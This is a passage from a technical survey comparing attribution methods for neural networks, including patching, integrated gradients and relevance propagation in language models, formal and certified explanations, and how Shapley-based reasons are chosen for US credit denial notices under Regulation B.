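Researchers now use attribution methods to score the internal parts of language models as well as their inputs. These parts include neurons, attention heads (which move information from one word to another) and learned directions that combine many neurons. Researchers can check a score by changing the part and seeing how the output changes. Neither family does consistently better on these checks. Integrated gradients usually beats a single gradient, but a heuristic derived from LRP often matches or beats integrated gradients with about a tenth of the computation.

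### Changing one component at a time

The standard check is activation patching, which uses two prompts. In one popular task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives an apple to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". The second prompt changes the names. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt but gives one component the activation it had on the altered prompt. The component's effect is the resulting change in the output, usually measured in the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

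This is occlusion with the altered prompt as the baseline. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, notes as an advantage that the component only takes values a real prompt would produce. But the combination of one altered activation with many unaltered ones may still be unusual.

The drawback is that each component needs its own run of the model for every prompt, which takes a lot of computation. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, has 32,491 connections between components (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*).

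### One-step estimates

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects at once. If a component's activation is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the altered one, and $M$ is the output, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for every component. Hanna and colleagues point out that this method is essentially gradient times input with a baseline, and that it fails in the same way when the function is flat at the original activation. They tested it on subject-verb agreement, as in "the keys on the cabinet are". Its highest-ranked connections reproduced none of the model's behaviour until 1,000 of them were included, partly because the method had missed an essential connection near the input.

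Curvature causes errors even where the slope isn't zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that attribution patching's main error is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^T H \delta$, where $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. Most of this curvature comes from the layers after the component. Their curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching.

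The estimates work better in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them with measured effects in models that control robots, and in one of them the correlation was 0.089, which was not statistically significant.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients avoids flat spots by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues blended the prompts' word embeddings and found that five steps were enough. Another version blends activations instead.

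The choice of what to blend changes the answer. Suppose a component computes $u = x^2$, the output is $u^2$, and $x$ is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Replacing the component's activation lowers the output by 1. The estimates of this fall are:

| Method | Average slope | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, blending inputs | ⅔ | ⅔ |
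| Integrated gradients, blending the activation | 1 | 1 |

The last estimate is exact because of completeness. If only one component moves along the path, its attribution must equal the change in the output, which is what activation patching measures. But each component needs its own path. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten steps per attention head take about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion or more weights. Measuring a head's effect directly takes only one run, so this version needs more computation than the measurement it approximates. Faster versions blend the inputs or a whole layer at once, so completeness no longer guarantees the right score for each component.

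Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five most influential heads. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, attribution patching had an error of 18.1%, while integrated gradients with a separate ten-step path for each head had an error of 3.3%. On a factual task in the larger Gemma-2-2B, the errors were 51.7% and 40.6%. The errors for integrated gradients are puzzlingly large, since the method should converge on the exact answer. Taking more steps didn't reduce the error in Pythia-410M, where it was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.8% with about forty, so part of the error probably comes from something other than the approximation.

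### Relevance propagation in transformers

Ordinary gradients work badly on some components of transformers, the networks behind current language models. A normalisation layer divides a set of activations by their overall size, so doubling all of them leaves its output unchanged. With a zero baseline, the activations' gradient-times-input scores therefore add up to zero, even if the prediction depends on those activations.

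AttnLRP (2024) and RelP (2025) adapt LRP to transformers. *Matryoshka attribution* describes both as manual modifications of backpropagation. RelP, the method of Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients that follow special rules:

- In a normalisation layer, the divisor counts as a constant.
- Some activation functions multiply a number by a factor that depends on that number. The factor counts as a constant.
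- Where the network multiplies two signals, each gets half the usual gradient.

Another rule treats attention weights as constants, but Jafari and colleagues did not use it in their experiments. They correlated each method's estimates with measured effects on 100 pairs of prompts for the Mary-and-John task. The table shows the results for attention layers and for MLP layers, which process each word separately.

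| Model | Attention, attribution patching | Attention, RelP | MLP, attribution patching | MLP, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models and three types of component. Its correlations were much lower for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, than for the others.

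RelP also compares well with integrated gradients. Jafari and colleagues found the two about equally good at identifying important parts of a very small model, although integrated gradients took ten steps. Arora, Wu and colleagues compared them on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). RelP did better in almost all settings, with one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 of the neurons it selected were enough to reproduce nearly all the behaviour, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. Sometimes the choice of method makes little difference. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), 44 of the top 50 neurons in Pythia-1B were the same for both methods.

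RelP gives up implementation invariance. As with Deep SHAP, the halving rule's scores for a product of three features depend on the order of multiplication. If all three equal 1, the one multiplied last gets ½ and the others get ¼ each. Arora and colleagues use the halving rule because it preserves completeness, but completeness can conflict with accuracy for single components. In this example, setting any one feature to 0 lowers the output by 1, as the ordinary gradient predicts. If this kind of error shrank all the estimates by the same factor, a correlation wouldn't reveal it.

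Modifying the backward pass doesn't always help. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduces GIM, which corrects for cases where attention shifts to other words and hides the influence of an attention score. The paper reports state-of-the-art results at finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. But when Zhang and Wang tested GIM on the effects of individual heads, it was significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. In GPT-2, its error on the Mary-and-John task was 54.7%, three times that of attribution patching. Zhang and Wang conclude that measuring single components accurately and finding groups of components are separate goals.

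### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network that can produce a behaviour without the rest. To test one, researchers keep its connections intact and give all the others their activations from the altered prompt. Mueller and colleagues do this for circuits of many sizes and average the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's. A score of 0 is best. These are some of their results, where "names" is the Mary-and-John task and "choice" is multiple-choice questions about colours:

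| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Choice, Qwen-2.5 | Choice, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

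Blending inputs has the best (lowest) average over all 11 combinations of model and task, at 0.068, narrowly ahead of attribution patching at 0.075 and further ahead of blending activations at 0.095. On Llama, the largest model, attribution patching matches or beats blending inputs on four of five tasks. Attribution patching takes one step, blending inputs takes five, and blending activations takes five for every layer.

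Activation patching does badly on Qwen, even though it measures effects exactly. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. It also measures each connection separately, and those effects may not predict what happens when thousands of connections change together. Occlusion has the same weakness when features interact.

A method can find better circuits without estimating individual effects more accurately. Hanna and colleagues found that integrated gradients produced circuits at least as faithful as those from attribution patching on all six of their tasks, though its total estimation error was not consistently lower. Its advantage was in ranking roughly the top 50 connections.

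*Matryoshka attribution*, the current leader on one of the benchmark's public rankings, belongs to neither family. It learns its scores by repeatedly keeping a random number of components, replacing the rest and adjusting the scores to preserve the behaviour. After one training step, the scores equal a version of integrated gradients on average, so the later steps distinguish the two methods. It scored 5.6 on the ranking, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The ranking averages the share of the behaviour that the circuits recover, so circuits that matched the model exactly would score 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits exaggerate the behaviour, which is useful for finding parts that promote it but is not evidence that the circuits closely match the model.

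Another approach corrects fast estimates with a few exact measurements. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that attribution patching often errs in the same direction for many neurons on the same prompt. They measure a small representative sample, take the median error and correct all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. They use the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same amount of time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. In a model with 32 billion weights, where they measured about 1% of the neurons in each layer tested, it lowered the error by 14–18%. The sample has to be representative, because basing the correction on the neurons with the largest estimates increased the error in eight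 of nine settings.

### SHAP on learned directions

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also study directions found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few directions from a large learned set. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP on 116 such directions in GPT-2 small. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the directions whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probe. They then strengthened each direction inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

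| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, neural probe | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient times input, neural probe | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

On the neural probe, the attribution methods agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much more than any of them agreed with the interventions. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that they describe the language model correctly.

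However, the study is a poor test of Shapley values. SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions measured effects in GPT-2, which may use the directions differently. Even a perfect explanation of the probe could correlate weakly with those effects.

Average SHAP values predicted the direction of the effect poorly for an even simpler reason. For a linear probe, the average SHAP value of an activation direction is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 reviews tested and in the 100 background reviews. Both sets came from the same collection, so this difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is close to random. The probe's weights don't depend on this difference, and they did predict the direction of the effect to some extent. SHAP values for individual reviews predicted it better than the averages did, but the correlations were still only about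 0.1.

### A function or an implementation?

Whether a method satisfies the axioms does not predict how well its attributions match the effects of interventions. RelP is usually more accurate than attribution patching, even though only attribution patching satisfies implementation invariance. GIM also modifies the backward pass and is usually less accurate. Completeness guarantees the right answer when each component has its own path, but in that case measuring the effect directly is quicker.

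Implementation invariance is arguably the wrong requirement here. Two networks that compute the same function have the same inputs but may have no neurons in common, so someone studying one network's neurons has no reason to want the same scores for both.

But this argument doesn't justify RelP's failure to satisfy implementation invariance. Suppose we keep a component and replace everything after it with a different implementation of the same function of its activation. Activation patching gives the same effect as before, and so does its one-step estimate. RelP can give a different score, as in the product of three features, and then at most one of its two scores can equal the measured effect. It is therefore still reasonable to require implementation invariance for the part of the network after the component.

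RelP does well despite violating this requirement, probably because its rules suit the few types of component that most transformers are built from. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that users have to choose rules for each architecture. Good results on one architecture therefore don't guarantee good results on another, and users still need to check a sample of scores by direct intervention.

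## What other guarantees can an explanation carry?

An axiom guarantees that an attribution method has a certain property on every network. Users often need a guarantee about one network and one input, such as that the watermark on this X-ray could not have changed the diagnosis. Researchers have found several ways to obtain such guarantees, but each applies only to a precisely stated claim, and some require far more resources than others.

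### Asking the model directly

The simplest way to find out what happens when a feature changes is to change it and run the model again. A rejected applicant who wants to know whether another 5,000 euros of income would raise their score can run the model once with the higher income and doesn't need an attribution. Showing that a feature has no effect over a whole range of values takes more work, because a few runs could miss the values where it matters.

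Alongside their impossibility theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their test draws $n$ random values of the feature from a range of width $\delta$ next to its current value, runs the model on each, and reports an effect if the output ever changes. It never reports an effect that isn't there. If the output does change by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range, the test detects this with probability

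$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $L$ is a limit on the model's steepness: the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the feature. If the output has moved by $\varepsilon$ at some value, it cannot return to its original level within a distance of $\varepsilon / L$ on either side. Any query in this stretch, which is $2\varepsilon / L$ wide, reveals the effect, and $2\varepsilon / (L\delta)$ is the chance that a random query lands there. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the chance is 0.4, so five queries detect the effect $1 - 0.6^5 = 92\%$ of the time.

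If ten features can change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a query has to land in the right stretch for all ten. The chance of that falls to $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting the effect over 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. They also prove that in the worst case, the number of runs needed by any test based only on queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

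The formula is too optimistic if the largest change is at the end of the range, for example because the output is flat at first and then starts to rise. Half of the stretch then lies outside the range, so the chance per query is only 0.2 for one feature and $0.2^{10}$ for ten. Evenly spaced queries avoid this problem. In the example, every value in the range is less than 0.01 from one of the points at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the range, so querying all three always reveals the effect. The table shows how many queries each approach needs, where random queries must detect the effect at least 90% of the time.

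| Features changed together | Random queries, by the formula | Random queries, largest change at the end of the range | Evenly spaced queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 10 | About 22,000 | About 22 million | 59,049 |

A single query that changes the output proves that the feature matters, whatever the value of $L$. But finding no change proves little without a limit on steepness, and a useful limit is hard to calculate for a large network. A cautious overestimate requires more queries. With $L = 10$, the formula requires 57 queries for one feature instead of 5.

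Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They used networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. To find the right answers, they ran each network on 20 copies of each input with one feature shifted by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

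The queries were correct by definition because they tested the same changes that the questions were about. They also took less computation than SHAP on the tables. Querying ten features twenty times each takes 200 runs, while each SHAP explanation sampled 500 groups of features and 100 background examples.

### Features that fix the prediction

A formal explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a sufficient set of features, as defined earlier. If these features keep their values, the prediction cannot change, whatever values the other features take. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network that has three features and two classes. For the input $(0, 1, 1)$, the network's scores are 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2, so it predicts class 2.

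Suppose the second and third features stay at 1, while the first can take any value from 0 to 1. One hidden unit adds the third feature to twice the first and twice the second, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Passing such ranges through the rest of the network gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. These ranges don't overlap, so fixing the second and third features is enough to guarantee the prediction.

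The set of all features is always sufficient, so only smaller sets are informative. The usual algorithm starts with every feature and checks each in turn, dropping it if the guarantee still holds without it. The result is minimal, in that no remaining feature can be dropped, but there may be other minimal sets. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income and either savings or a guarantor, and an applicant has all three. Income and savings form one minimal set, and income and a guarantor form another. Which one the algorithm returns depends on the order in which it checks the features, so an applicant who sees only the first might wrongly conclude that the guarantor was irrelevant. If the baseline is an applicant with none of the three, the Shapley values are ⅔ for income and ⅙ for each of the others. Savings and the guarantor get equal credit, but the values don't show that either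 would be enough alongside income.

Passing ranges through a network is quick, but in larger networks the ranges often become too wide to settle the question. An exact check is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues note that finding a minimal set also takes one check per feature. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with each pixel as a feature, would need 50,176 checks.

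Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that this is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP. The result holds even for models that add up small networks, each using only a few features. If the features interact in suitably simple ways, however, the number of checks falls from exponential to linear. The paper reports that verifiers, the programs that carry out these checks, still don't scale to state-of-the-art networks.

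Bassan and colleagues reduce the work by merging units that behave similarly. The smaller network returns a range guaranteed to contain the original network's output, so any set of features sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails, they enlarge the smaller network and try again. This method produced smaller explanations in less time than earlier verification methods. Heuristic methods usually chose sets that were not sufficient.

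Many of these methods let the other features vary only within a small distance of their current values, which makes the checks more feasible but weakens the guarantee. If no change within that distance can alter the prediction, the empty set is sufficient and the explanation names no features. If the features can take any value, the guarantee has to cover combinations that never occur, and the set may include features that realistic inputs would not require. The user must therefore choose a range, much as a user of integrated gradients must choose a baseline.

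### Stability certificates

A stability certificate starts from an ordinary attribution. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) keep the features with the highest scores, set the rest to zero, and ask whether restoring some of the others could change the prediction. In one example, a network recognised a goldfish from the quarter of a photograph that SHAP ranked highest, but restoring one more patch changed the prediction to "axolotl". With 16 of 64 patches kept, there are $2^{48}$ ways to restore the others, or about 280 trillion, which is too many to check individually.

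Xue and colleagues get around this by changing the network. Their smoothed network averages the original network's outputs over copies of the input, each of which keeps any given feature with probability $\lambda$. Restoring a feature affects only the copies that keep it, so no class probability can change by more than $\lambda$. Restoring $r$ features can lower the leading class by at most $\lambda r$ and raise the runner-up by the same amount. If their probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the certificate therefore covers any addition of up to

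$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}$$

features. With $\lambda = ¼$ and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, this is 1.4, so the certificate covers one restored feature. Even if the network were completely certain, it would cover only two.

A smaller $\lambda$ extends the certificate but hides more of the input, which lowers accuracy. The drop was larger for a ResNet-50 than for transformers. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed network. Smoothing takes a manageable amount of computation, since 64 runs on suitably chosen copies give the exact average. The certificates are very conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the prediction, the smoothed network often kept its prediction with up to half of the features restored.

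Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, offer a guarantee that is only probabilistic but applies to the original network. They restore random sets of up to $r$ features and estimate how often the prediction stays the same, which they call the stability rate. By their formula, 150 samples are enough to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence, regardless of the number of features. If restoring 299 random sets never changes the prediction, one can be 95% confident that at most 1% of such sets would change it.

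A high stability rate can still hide a failure like the goldfish. Jin and colleagues divide each photograph into 196 patches and select 49, leaving 147 unselected. Suppose that restoring one particular patch always changes the prediction. Only about 2% of the possible additions of up to three patches include it, so the stability rate is still about 98%. Restoring the 147 patches one at a time would find the problem with certainty in 147 runs.

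Stability also doesn't show that the selected features explain the prediction. A network that gave every input the same answer would be perfectly stable for any selection, so Jin and colleagues included random selections for comparison. On image networks, every attribution method they tested had a higher stability rate than random selection. LIME and SHAP did best, ahead of integrated gradients, so the ranking didn't follow the division between axiomatic and heuristic methods. On a language network, the differences between methods were less clear.

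### Training a model for its explanations

Developers can also build a model so that its explanations are accurate, as Hesse and colleagues did on a small scale by removing bias terms. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. An attribution must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone intervenes on the model, and the intervention must be of a kind that occurred in training.

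The second requirement is meant to avoid off-distribution inputs. Steerling-8B learned to fill in words hidden behind a mask symbol, so a masked word is an in-distribution input that carries no information. During instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, a similar earlier model was trained with only the answers masked. Madsen and colleagues also masked words in the prompts, so that masked prompts would stay in-distribution.

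For input words, Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline. Training included masked words, but the path from the baseline to the input may still contain inputs unlike the training data, because the model was never trained on blends of a word and the mask. The attributions may also fail the first requirement. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change in output when only that word is masked, but completeness guarantees only that the attributions add up to the effect of masking all the words. None of the four interpretability metrics they track measures how far the attributions are from the effects of masking each word alone. To measure one word's importance directly, a user can mask it and run the model again.

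The guarantee is stronger for concepts. Just before its final layer, the model expresses its internal state as a sum of concept directions and a remainder. More than 33,000 of the concepts have labels that the developers prepared from text before training, and the model learned the others on its own. Because the final layer is linear, each concept's contribution to an output word's score can be computed exactly, and removing the concept at that point changes the score by that amount.

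This exactness follows from simple arithmetic. It doesn't show that a label describes its direction correctly, or why the earlier layers activated the concept. An automated judge gave the labels an average of 3.77 out of 5 for how well they matched the words that the directions favour. Labelled and unlabelled concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the contributions by size. Instruction tuning raised this share to 89.3%, but it also increased the overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts, which makes the division of credit between them less reliable.

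Madsen and colleagues also found that the model responded poorly to interventions that were not part of its training. They tried to steer its text towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to its internal state. After the first stage of training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly they steered. In a later experiment, they compared two training runs that differed only in whether they included short phases of training with such additions. Including these phases raised the quality of the steered text from 0.99 to 1.14 out of 2, but the presence of the intended concept only from 1.21 to 1.24.

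Steerling-8B performs worse than most of the models its developers compare it with. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks before instruction tuning and six afterwards.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
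| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so the gap doesn't measure how much interpretability reduces performance. Smaller models trained with and without the concept layer give a cleaner comparison. Across a thousandfold range of compute, error fell at least as fast with the layer as without it, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that any performance loss from the layer doesn't grow with scale. However, they acknowledge that the layer handicapped the smallest models, where it made up as much as 89% of the weights, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. This makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it probably is.

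## When does a practitioner need a guarantee?

A guarantee matters most to people who must act on an attribution they can't test. A rejected borrower can't rerun the lender's model, and a clinician with a patient waiting can't run experiments on a network. A developer looking for a bug can do both, so a rough method may be enough to suggest where to look. The kind of guarantee needed also depends on what the attribution is supposed to establish, which the law partly settles in US consumer credit.

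### What a US lender has to disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has also required lenders to explain why they turned someone down. Shanklin and colleagues find that this requirement has two purposes. It makes lenders less likely to discriminate, and it helps applicants improve their applications or correct errors.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to disclose the "principal reasons" for a denial. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason. There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can be a short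 list of factor names, such as "length of residence", without amounts.

The reasons in a credit notice have to describe the model. If a scoring system penalised someone for the age of their car, the lender must say so even if the link to creditworthiness is unclear. This settles the earlier dispute for credit notices, where an attribution should credit the features the model responds to rather than the features related to the outcome. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Once a lender knows an applicant's payment history, their use of available credit may add little information about default, yet it can still account for much of a low score.

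If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons for the rejection must come from the officer's review, not from the model's score.

### Selecting the reasons with Shapley values

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing the reasons for a rejection. The method compares the rejected applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve, and uses single-baseline Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the method.

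They demonstrated it on simulated credit card data for 50,000 customers, with ten predictors. A neural network estimated each applicant's probability $p$ of default, and the lender rejected anyone whose probability exceeded 25%. The attributions explain the log-odds, $\log(p / (1-p))$, because such models are usually fitted on that scale. The reference applicant was at the 75th percentile on every predictor and had a default probability of 1.6%. The two rejected applicants had probabilities of 29.4% and 85.8%.

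Several predictors measured nearly the same thing, so Nair and colleagues combined them into five factors:

| Factor | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Balances | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Use of available credit | 0.018 | −0.018 |
| Overdue accounts | 0 | 4.476 |
| **Difference in log-odds** | **3.24** | **5.91** |

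A two-reason notice would list credit history and inquiries for the first applicant, and overdue accounts and credit history for the second. The second notice depends on how the predictors are grouped. If the ten predictors are scored separately, two measures of overdue accounts score 1.850 and 1.712, ahead of credit history at 1.565, so the notice would give practically the same reason twice and omit credit history.

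With so few predictors, the lender can calculate the Shapley values exactly, without sampling error. Nair and colleagues also constrained the network so that its predicted risk can only rise, or only fall, as each of six predictors increases. These six include the age of the credit history and the number of inquiries. Their attributions therefore can't have the wrong sign.

### What the axioms secure

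Completeness ensures that the five contributions add up to the whole difference of 3.24, with no joint effect counted twice. This helps the bank's reviewers, who can check the sum. The applicant sees only which factors ranked highest, and completeness alone doesn't determine that ranking.

The dummy axiom is closer to what the regulation requires. Single-baseline Shapley values are zero for any factor the model doesn't use, so a lender that selects reasons with them can't name a factor that was never scored. Conditional Shapley values can be nonzero for such a factor, so a lender that used them could give a false reason.

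With the axioms, the lender must still decide how to group the predictors, how many reasons to give, which scale to explain and, most importantly, whom to use as the reference applicant.

### Choosing the reference applicant

Nair and colleagues say that their method works with any approved reference point, and they describe several. Lenders commonly use an applicant with the best or nearly the best values of every predictor, though a median applicant is arguably more reasonable. The most favourable choice for the applicant is the nearest point that the model would approve, because it shows the smallest changes needed. But the approval boundary is itself an estimate, and a different reference for every applicant may be hard to explain to customers. The lender could also use the nearest approved point that changes only the factors an applicant can realistically improve.

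The first applicant in the table shows how much this matters. The approval cutoff, a 25% default probability, corresponds to log-odds of −1.10. The applicant's log-odds were −0.88, so they missed approval by only 0.22. The attributions add up to more than fourteen times that gap, and most of that total is the difference between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one. Three credit inquiries in the past year contributed 1.01, and the model's response to inquiries was mostly linear, so each added about 0.34. Although credit history has the largest attribution, one fewer inquiry would probably have been enough for approval.

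Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender rejected the applicant instead of approving them, and applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying. The CFPB's commentary gives this some support, since one method it accepts is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score. On a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor, Shapley values averaged over those people give the same ranking.

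The commentary also accepts a comparison with the average for all applicants, so lenders can choose between references that can give different reasons. Applicants who score close to the threshold can also have very different records. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, then used the same model to compare the applicant with two groups who had narrowly passed. The delinquency contributed most to the low score when the group was a broad sample. When the group had more similar delinquency histories and used 27% of their credit on average, revolving credit contributed most.

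### When two factors matter only together

Even with a fixed reference, the lender has to decide how to treat interactions. Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only if the applicant has both. Delinquency raises them by 3 and credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is fixed |
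|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. But fixing either of the omitted factors would help more than fixing either of the named ones. If the applicant had missed approval by 3.5, correcting their use of credit alone would have been enough for approval, while correcting delinquency or inquiries alone would not have been. And if the credit bureau had misreported their use of credit, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

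Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone has the opposite weakness, which occlusion shares. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, both get a score of zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose this ranking as a replacement. They conclude that a lender using Shapley values has to justify the way they divide joint effects, because the regulation doesn't require it.

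Scale matters here too, because Nair and colleagues' method also works on probabilities, and using them can reverse the ranking. Suppose the reference applicant in the four-factor example has log-odds of −7, a default probability of about 0.1%. The rejected applicant's log-odds are then 2.5, a default probability of 92%. The Shapley values for the probability are 26 percentage points each for credit history and use of credit, 22 for delinquency and 18 for inquiries, so the notice lists the two factors it previously omitted. If the reference applicant's default probability is 1.6% instead, delinquency and inquiries rank first again, even though completeness holds in every case.

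A lender could reduce the problem by calculating both rankings and disclosing the leading factors from each, up to about four. The second ranking takes only one extra model run per factor. In this example, the notice would list all four factors.

### The law as it stands

The CFPB issued circulars about these notices in 2022 and 2023. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it made clear that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a Federal Register (2025) notice on 12 May. It said that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that it was reducing its enforcement to what the statutes require. Guidance of this kind is generally not binding, so the withdrawal left the duty itself intact.

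The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective 90 days later, made larger changes to the regulation. Under the rule, the Act no longer covers neutral practices that merely have unequal effects on protected groups. It still covers neutral criteria that a lender uses as proxies to intentionally favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. An attribution might show that a postcode lowered someone's score, but it can't show why the lender included postcodes.

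The rule didn't amend the section on notices, and the CFPB says it creates no new or revised disclosure requirements. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the rule. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), the suit concerns unequal effects, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, not the notices.

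EU law requires a different kind of explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that such people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. A lender can find this out by running the model on changed data, but Shapley values don't provide it.

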